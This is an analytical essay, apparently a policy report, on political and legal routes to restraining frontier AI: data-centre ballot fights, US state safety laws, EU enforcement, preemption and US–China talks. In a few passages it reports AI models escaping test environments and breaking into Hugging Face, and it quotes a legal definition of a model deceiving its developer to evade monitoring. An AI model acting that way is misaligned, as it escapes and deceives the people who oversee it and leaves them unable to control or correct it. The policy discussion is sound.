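Opponents of data centres have the numbers that the protesters lack. In November 2026, American voters decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in ten states by Political Wire's count (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages that worked with the campaign group Conserve Ohio amended their charters. Several Ohio measures won 70% of the vote or more.

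Opponents had also disrupted many projects before the election. The figures in the table come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026), and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Estimated value |
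|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Relae, a climate company | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae left out projects that were only delayed, so the last row does not show that opposition faded over the summer. By Relae's count, cancellations had more than doubled from seven in the same quarter of 2025.

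Epoch AI estimates that data centres cost $44 billion per gigawatt, so $130 billion would pay for about three gigawatts, or nearly three sites the size of Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle. Losing that much computing power would matter a great deal to frontier developers. But the estimate is rough, many of the projects may only be delayed, and not every data centre trains frontier models.

Some projects also move. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that met resistance in Memphis and went across the state line. The think tank Brookings says that at least 100 localities have approved pauses, but doesn't expect these to slow the national momentum behind construction. In February, by contrast, Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) argued that local opposition might already be slowing the boom. Both could be partly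 right, since total construction can keep growing, but more slowly than it would have without the opposition. In September, Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reported that developers were turning to more flexible designs and alternative technologies.

Residents can block a data centre, but most who do so are not trying to restrain frontier AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution to the list. A company could meet these concerns and still train a more dangerous model in the same building. If a shortage of sites made computing power more expensive, the richest frontier developers could probably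 outbid universities and smaller companies for it.

Statewide limits would be harder to avoid. New York has imposed a moratorium, and the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for one. But other states have narrowed the grounds on which a locality can refuse a permit, according to *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Most local moratoriums are pauses while officials write standards, as Aton reports in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Officials also want the jobs. Maine's current governor vetoed a moratorium in April because it had no exemption for a $550 million project in a former mill town (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

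### Whether to build a mass movement

Some advocates want to unite all these groups in a mass movement because they think politicians act when organised voters press them. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. Safety researchers are too few to be such a constituency, and the industry has more money, so they need the support of people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. McCoy considers these worries symptoms of the same problem, a small group of unaccountable companies, so he thinks people who organise around one of them could also come to support limits on frontier AI.

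Leicht agreed in September 2025 that public support matters, but he doubts that a movement could direct it usefully, because supporters need a simple demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy keeps changing. If people had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, they would now be asking for something unworkable. They would also have trouble telling whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths, and could move from seat belts to speed limits if that would save more lives. Leicht expects more attractive causes to take over such a movement.

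He also thinks a movement could damage what safety advocates already have. If donors pay to organise the public, officials may dismiss even spontaneous concern as manufactured. Opponents would also blame respected experts for whatever the most extreme protester did. He prefers narrow groups that can honestly speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode.

The events of 2026 only partly support McCoy's view of politicians. The government shut down Fable 5 without organised public demand, but the order lasted only 18 days. Laws such as SB 53 and the local bans on data centres had organised constituencies behind them and have lasted longer. Officials may need a constituency to make a permanent rule but not to respond to an emergency. This conclusion is tentative because Anthropic also supported the state laws, and its support may have made the difference.

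Leicht was right that popular anger would concentrate on other issues, as the data-centre votes showed. But safety advocates did not start the data-centre campaign, so it did not drift away from their aims. Humans First is closer to the populist group he feared, and it asked for mandatory testing and approval of frontier models, which is very specific for a public demand. The rejection of the Trahan-Obernolte draft is better evidence for his view. But the groups in that alliance were mostly the narrow kind he prefers, and they still could not make the trade he wanted.

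His fear for experts' credibility has not come true so far, even after the petrol bomb. The charge that public concern is manufactured may be a bigger problem. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among those who signed the conservative letter. A hostile official could cite his signature to call the letter the work of an established lobby, even if the pastors who signed were sincere.

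Nobody has built a mass movement for limits on frontier AI, so McCoy's larger claim is untested. PauseAI's record turnout of 300 is discouraging, but it is poor evidence about what a campaign could achieve if it began with concerns about jobs or children.

### Backlash against the appearance of seeking power

Safety advocates may provoke resistance even without a mass movement. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He means that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its concerns when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo does not think this makes its members selfish, and he accepts that nobody can achieve much without some power.

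Outsiders cannot easily check a group's motives, because sincere and selfish groups would often act the same way. Ngo argues that people therefore resist whichever group would gain power, even if its arguments are good. His examples include criticism of billionaires who fund safety work, conspiratorial press coverage, and the rise of a movement for faster AI development built around open-source models. He expects these struggles to become harder as more people realise that control over AI is worth fighting for, because some of them will be extremely good at winning.

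His remedy is to seek legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and building safeguards against anyone gaining too much power. He would also worry less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, because he expects capable people to become concerned as the danger becomes more obvious. This part of his argument supports the expectation that safety-minded actors will gain power as the danger grows. But growing danger also attracts rivals, so safety advocates could lose even if they gain allies.

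One objection is that AI companies seek power far more openly than safety groups do and have still gained a lot of it. Ngo replies that people already expect this of companies and distrust them for it. That is true, but the companies' success also suggests that a determined group can survive a backlash, and some safety advocates may conclude that they should get better at political fights.

A later reviewer of the essay thought Ngo had underestimated polarisation. The reviewer argued that American politics will split any prominent issue along party lines, however cooperative its advocates are, so advocates must accept some polarisation to get enough attention to pass laws. So far the split has been modest. Bannon and Rice signed the same declaration, and Data Center Watch found that legislators in both parties had proposed statewide moratoriums. This could change quickly if one party made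 restraining frontier AI its own cause.

Leicht explains the attacks differently. In *The Devil You Know*, written in late 2025, he argues that Sacks and other Republicans from the technology industry criticised safety advocates partly because doing so carried little political risk. No Republican senator belonged to the safety movement, whereas dismissing fears about jobs or children would have offended powerful members of their own party. If he is right, safety advocates are attacked because they are weak, and would be attacked less if they had more allies. Ngo's account, however, suggests that gaining influence would bring more attacks.

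Both explanations fit some of what happened in 2026. The Future of Life Institute still faced fierce criticism from Silicon Valley and the White House when it launched its declaration with conservative and religious support, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). This favours Ngo's explanation. But when Sacks accused supporters of a slowdown of bad faith in September, he meant wealthy AI companies, not the pastors who had asked for government approval in May. Conservative allies may therefore offer some protection. Leicht warns against relying on them, though, because populists can easily propose strict AI bills while others govern, and might lose interest once they had to carry them out.

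## What governments can legally make developers do

The fourth premise is that the power of those who want restraint becomes rules that bind every developer that matters. This depends first on what happens inside each country, because even after a coalition wins a vote, officials must be able to apply the new law to a company that dislikes it. A government needs formal authority, meaning a legal power to demand something and to punish a refusal. Without it, even an expert can only ask to see a model. The government also needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to judge what a developer tells them, or it has to take the company's word. Finally, it needs leaders who are willing to act against a rich company.

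### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047 would have imposed stronger restraints on developers than any state law on frontier AI passed since. Before starting to train a large model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and some fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a rule aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

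A year later he signed SB 53, which drew on advice from experts he had consulted after the veto. The law makes developers publish information about their models, whereas the EU has them report to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. In July 2025 it still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators later removed that requirement. A later Assembly analysis shows that they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excluded some kinds of incident unless they caused harm.

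New York also weakened its RAISE Act before settling on a final text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that required yearly independent audits. An early text also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text of March 2026 has neither the audits nor the ban. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

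Illinois restored the audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that these states have in effect set a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

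The table compares these laws with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The American entries come from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Training-compute threshold | Main duties | Highest fine | Start | Step on the ladder |
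|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a statement with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Disclosure |
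| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Disclosure, with outside checks on compliance |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Up to blocking a release |

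### What the state laws can compel

All three state laws let the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. This brings a voluntary promise closer to a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law, so the pledge probably never had legal force. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises or word them loosely.

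In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the state's attorney general can seek the fine in court. New York and Illinois also leave such cases to their attorneys general, so enforcement depends heavily on one elected official in each state.

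The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Under all three laws, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm (the laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage);
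- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No one is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could have applied. A lawyer could argue that escaping from a test environment is different from deceiving the developer. If that argument holds, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report one of the clearest warnings of the year. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, but a law that depends on harm will tend to miss the warnings most useful to legislators.

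The Illinois audits are also easy to overrate. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework and describes any serious departures, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the findings. An honest audit could still embarrass a company that falsely claimed to run tests, especially since the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

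A $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. The main duties apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year, so the fine is at most about 18 hours of revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model would save money by breaking the law. Most large companies would probably comply regardless, because a public finding that they had lied about safety could lose them customers and invite other lawsuits. In Europe the fine itself is a stronger deterrent, since a company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion.

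### Europe's power to keep a model off the market

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, says the Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents, require access to models and evaluate them, order companies to correct problems, impose fines, and make developers withdraw models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

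Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that they must address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as well as threats to fundamental rights. These risks are close to the ones that worry safety advocates, and the duties apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

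The EU had meanwhile relaxed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in June 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The duties on frontier developers were not delayed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they mainly gave Brussels more time. As her objection shows, postponed rules are easy to attack. Companies that won one delay will probably ask for another, and could ask to delay the rules on frontier models too.

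### Whether any government can stop a training run

None of these four laws clearly lets officials stop a company from training a dangerous model. The EU's Act comes closest to controlling a finished product, but it largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep the model out of Europe, but the company could still train it elsewhere and use it internally.

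From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. In principle this covers training, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners, its offices and the people officials should contact. Neither law lets officials reject a filing because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For now, the requirement creates a register of developers and would not delay a training run, though a legislature could later turn it into a licence.

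Older federal powers might do more. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The federal reporting duty had lasted about 15 months and ended without a vote in Congress.

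The export-control order of June 2026 was more forceful, since it covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Frontier companies employ many foreign researchers, so if officials imposed the same bar on a model still in training, the developer might have to stop work on it, or at least rearrange its teams. Such an order would stretch a law written to keep technology from other countries, and a company could challenge it in court. But the June order suggests that Washington could interrupt training in an emergency, even though Congress has never given it a power designed for that.

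Emergency orders are quick because they need no new law, but officials can drop them just as quickly. A statute that set out in advance which test results justify stopping a model would be fairer to the companies and harder for an unwilling president to ignore.

### Who would do the inspecting

The EU has legal authority over AI developers but few people to enforce it. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they divided their time equally among ten developers, there would be fewer than four staff for each. Those few people might have to check evidence from a company with thousands of engineers about a model it released a week earlier.

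Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, Gao reports. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. National governments have been slower still. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, but it suggests that enforcing the Act is not a priority for most national governments.

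Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies agreeing to be tested, because the government gave it no legal power to demand a model or block its release. The government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became the institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its researchers found and reported cases of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacking their way out of tests. The institute has considerable influence because companies and other governments read its results, but it has very little capacity to constrain developers.

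The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million for the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Companies give it access to their models by agreement, and the executive order of June 2026 kept early access voluntary. The center could become much more important if Congress made its tests compulsory, but it would then need many more staff and would have to compete with the companies to hire them.

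New York and Illinois will partly address the shortage of money by charging each large developer a share of the cost of running their laws. New York's new office, part of the state's financial regulator, can also write rules and add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. The regulator is used to supervising rich companies that know more than it does, but it has no particular expertise in AI, and having money for staff does not guarantee that good candidates will apply.

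### The Pentagon against Anthropic's limits

Governments do not always use their power to make AI safer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic remove self-imposed limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic's contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission for any lawful use and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

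Officials threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies that a foreign adversary could exploit. Dario Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. When the deadline came, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

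Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, which the department had issued under a different law. These interim rulings left Anthropic free to work with other agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued.

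The government did not get the company to drop either limit, but it penalized the company for its caution and could turn to a competitor the same day, which other developers will have noticed. The dispute also complicates the case for giving the state more power over AI. An official who can order a developer to add a safeguard may also be able to order it to remove one, and the same administration tried both with the same company within four months. Safety advocates who want a strong regulator therefore have good reason to ask for narrow powers, published criteria and appeals to a court, even though these would slow the regulator down.

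### The fight over state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule would be simpler than fifty state rules, and that catastrophic risks are a national matter. Opponents reply that states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has not, so preemption could remove the weak rules that exist without replacing them.

Congress first tried preemption without offering anything in return. The moratorium that the Senate struck out in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. President Trump then acted alone. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did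 not deter new ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

The Great American AI Act, the Trahan-Obernolte draft of June 2026, offered a trade. States would lose the power to enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording describes the three frontier laws almost exactly. In return, large developers would have to disclose and address catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The federal government would license and oversee the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

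The 269-page draft was stronger on audits than Illinois's law, but it pleased few people. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The length of the freeze on state legislation was a reasonable concern. The Illinois law, which added audits to SB 53's requirements, was signed only nine months after SB 53, so a three-year freeze could have prevented several more steps of that size.

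A Senate proposal in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on interviews with two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

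Its negotiators are unusually well placed to pass legislation. John Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority, Ted Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Amy Klobuchar is the senior Democrat in the talks. But in mid-September they had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that companies work with government experts. The choice of tester may matter more than the power to block, because if developers could choose a friendly one, officials might rarely see evidence that would justify blocking anything.

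Neither proposal had become law by early December. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The president can still veto a bill. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda but will still matter, because the Democrats will need Republican votes to get past a filibuster.

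### Steps or substitutes

Supporters of weak laws usually defend them as steps towards stronger ones, and two years of legislation offer some evidence for this. SB 1047 failed, but it led to SB 53, whose definitions New York and Illinois copied almost word for word. Illinois then added an audit requirement. It also protected that requirement by letting developers follow a federal standard in place of the state's own rules only if the standard includes independent audits, a condition that Morrison Foerster did not find in California's or New York's law. Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verifiers, according to DLA Piper, and by September senators from both parties were discussing a power to block models.

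On the opposite reading, weak laws relieve the pressure for stronger ones. A legislator can claim to have dealt with the danger, and a developer can point to its compliance, even if it was already publishing a framework before the law required one. New York's record fits this reading better than Illinois's does, since its leaders had a bill that would have banned unreasonably risky releases and ended up with California's disclosure rules. When another state already has a modest law, a governor can easily present it as the sensible limit.

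Pressure for regulation continued after SB 53 passed. In the following year, Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, the president's allies asked for government approval of models, and Illinois passed legislation. But Mythos Preview and the summer's escapes also happened that year. Legislators may have asked for more because the danger had become more obvious, in which case they might have done the same, or acted even sooner, without SB 53.

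American drug law shows that the step-by-step route can work, but slowly. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely about honest labels. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and inspectors could seize it only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The 1906 law had given the government staff who could track down the bottles and explain which power they lacked. In 1938, 32 years after that law, the deaths led Congress to require proof of safety before sale.

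By contrast, the 1965 law that required a health warning on each cigarette packet also forbade states to require any other, and tobacco companies later used the warnings in court to argue that smokers had known the risk. The law became a substitute for stronger ones more because it banned them than because it was weak. By this standard, SB 53 and the laws that followed it are probably steps toward stronger laws, since they leave other states free to go further and create offices that can learn what is missing. A federal law that required only disclosure and overrode state laws would be much more like the cigarette label. The Senate draft could be a better exchange if the power to block models survives the negotiations, because no state would be giving up a power of that kind.

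## Agreements and pressure between states

If the Senate's draft became law, American officials could stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but not a Chinese company that trains its models in China and offers them to the rest of the world. The fourth premise therefore also requires governments to agree with or pressure each other, because no authority above them can impose a law. Carlsmith doubts that such an authority would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer, because of what else it could do with its power. He is more hopeful about restraint within countries than between them.

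### When one country slows down alone

Carlsmith gives the example of two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose one country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it wins and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, since winning would lower the risk and, if humanity survived, give the country more say over the world. But if both could hold back and cut the risk to 10%, a country that broke away would raise the risk by 40 percentage points.

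Whether this deters the country depends on how much it dislikes sharing power. Suppose its government values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at 0. Breaking away and winning is then worth 50. Holding back together is worth 90% of the value it puts on a world that neither side dominates, so a government that values such a world at less than about 56 would rush even if it accepted all the risk figures. States therefore face a harder version of the assurance problem than companies do, with a larger prize and no court to enforce a deal.

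The usual objection to restraining AI development in the United States is that China would continue regardless. This objection is weaker while American companies lead, because an American pause would hold back the world's most capable models until someone else caught up. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It gains no more time than the length of the lead, after which the country either resumes racing or falls behind.

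Control over chips can extend America's lead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on between one and three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear good under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Most of the crucial chip companies are in the United States and allied countries, so for now these countries can slow a rival as well as themselves. America would probably still be ahead after a pause of some months, but probably not after one of many years, especially as training becomes cheaper.

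### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first global AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit six months later, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. The United States also announced a network of government institutes for testing AI in 2024.

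*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the February 2025 summit in Paris, which, by contrast, mostly celebrated economic opportunity and ended with investment pledges of at least 100 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The G7 group of rich democracies also gave safety less attention. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The next global summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focused mainly on development and wider access to the technology.

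Official concern fell during those years even as models became far more capable. Kraus attributes part of the change to President Trump, who sees regulation as a threat to American companies. But France had changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules 18 months later, after the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that convinced many Americans they were in a race.

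Officials seem to have become less worried partly because AI became more capable. It became more valuable to governments before it did much visible harm, and each country came to have AI companies to protect. This counts against a simple version of the first two premises, in which more powerful AI steadily makes officials more worried.

The trend only partly reversed in 2026. Mythos Preview made frontier AI a national-security matter in Washington, and by autumn the American and Chinese presidents were discussing it in person. But governments did not return to the idea of common rules. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

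### Amodei's three kinds of agreement

Dario Amodei's own view of international agreement has changed. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing such a valuable technology. His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with them anyway, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance. He was no longer talking about stopping, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. ABC News lists the agreements he proposed, from the most feasible to the hardest:

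- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting customers make them;
- tests of each model before release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself.

Governments would give up very little by banning the use of AI for biological weapons, because nearly all of them have already renounced the weapons themselves. But the 1972 treaty that bans those weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it. Such a ban would also let developers keep building more capable models, as long as they added safeguards.

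Shared testing would reach the second step of the ladder of restraint, or the third if a model that failed could not go on sale. Countries might agree to use the same tests more readily than they would agree to share testers. Each government could test its own companies' models against an agreed standard, but its rivals would have to believe the results.

The speed limit is on the fourth step. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is helpful but makes the proposal look better than it is, because the gains from cheating on a speed limit compound. A country that hides ten missiles has only those ten extra, but if two countries agreed to improve their AI by 5% a month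 and one secretly managed 10%, it would be about 75% ahead after a year, and its lead would still be growing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

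The incident channel could be valuable. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was an accident. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is poor evidence that small agreements produce large ones. The two governments set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and a few weeks before they agreed the test-ban treaty, but they had been negotiating over tests since 1958. An incident channel also doesn't compel developers to do anything, so it is not on the ladder of restraint.

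The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October Trump had turned down proposals to cooperate on safety. He preferred a voluntary accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is broader than the one President Biden reached with Xi about nuclear decisions, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to monitoring the system. The understanding also limits only how armies use AI, not how companies develop it.

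BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety and reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. This gives little reason to expect restraint, particularly since Trump spoke against global rules on the same trip. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two men were warm towards each other but still divided over AI chips and export controls.

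In mid-September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. The autumn meetings produced more contact than this forecast might suggest, but nothing that would delay a model in either country.

### China's rules and stated position

In public, Xi has been more supportive of joint safety work than Trump. During the Washington visit he said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai.

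China's position also serves its interests. A country that is behind can gain from rules that slow the leader, and a government that calls for cooperation while its rival refuses looks responsible to the rest of the world. Xi may still be sincere, since Chinese leaders would lose as much as anyone if AI escaped human control. As with the United States, the best evidence of China's motives is what the government does to its own developers.

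Chinese officials can block the public release of some AI services, which no American statute on frontier AI allows. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the rules mostly regulate content, which must uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a dangerous model used for internal research could fall outside them. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would have based extra scrutiny on training compute, much as California later did.

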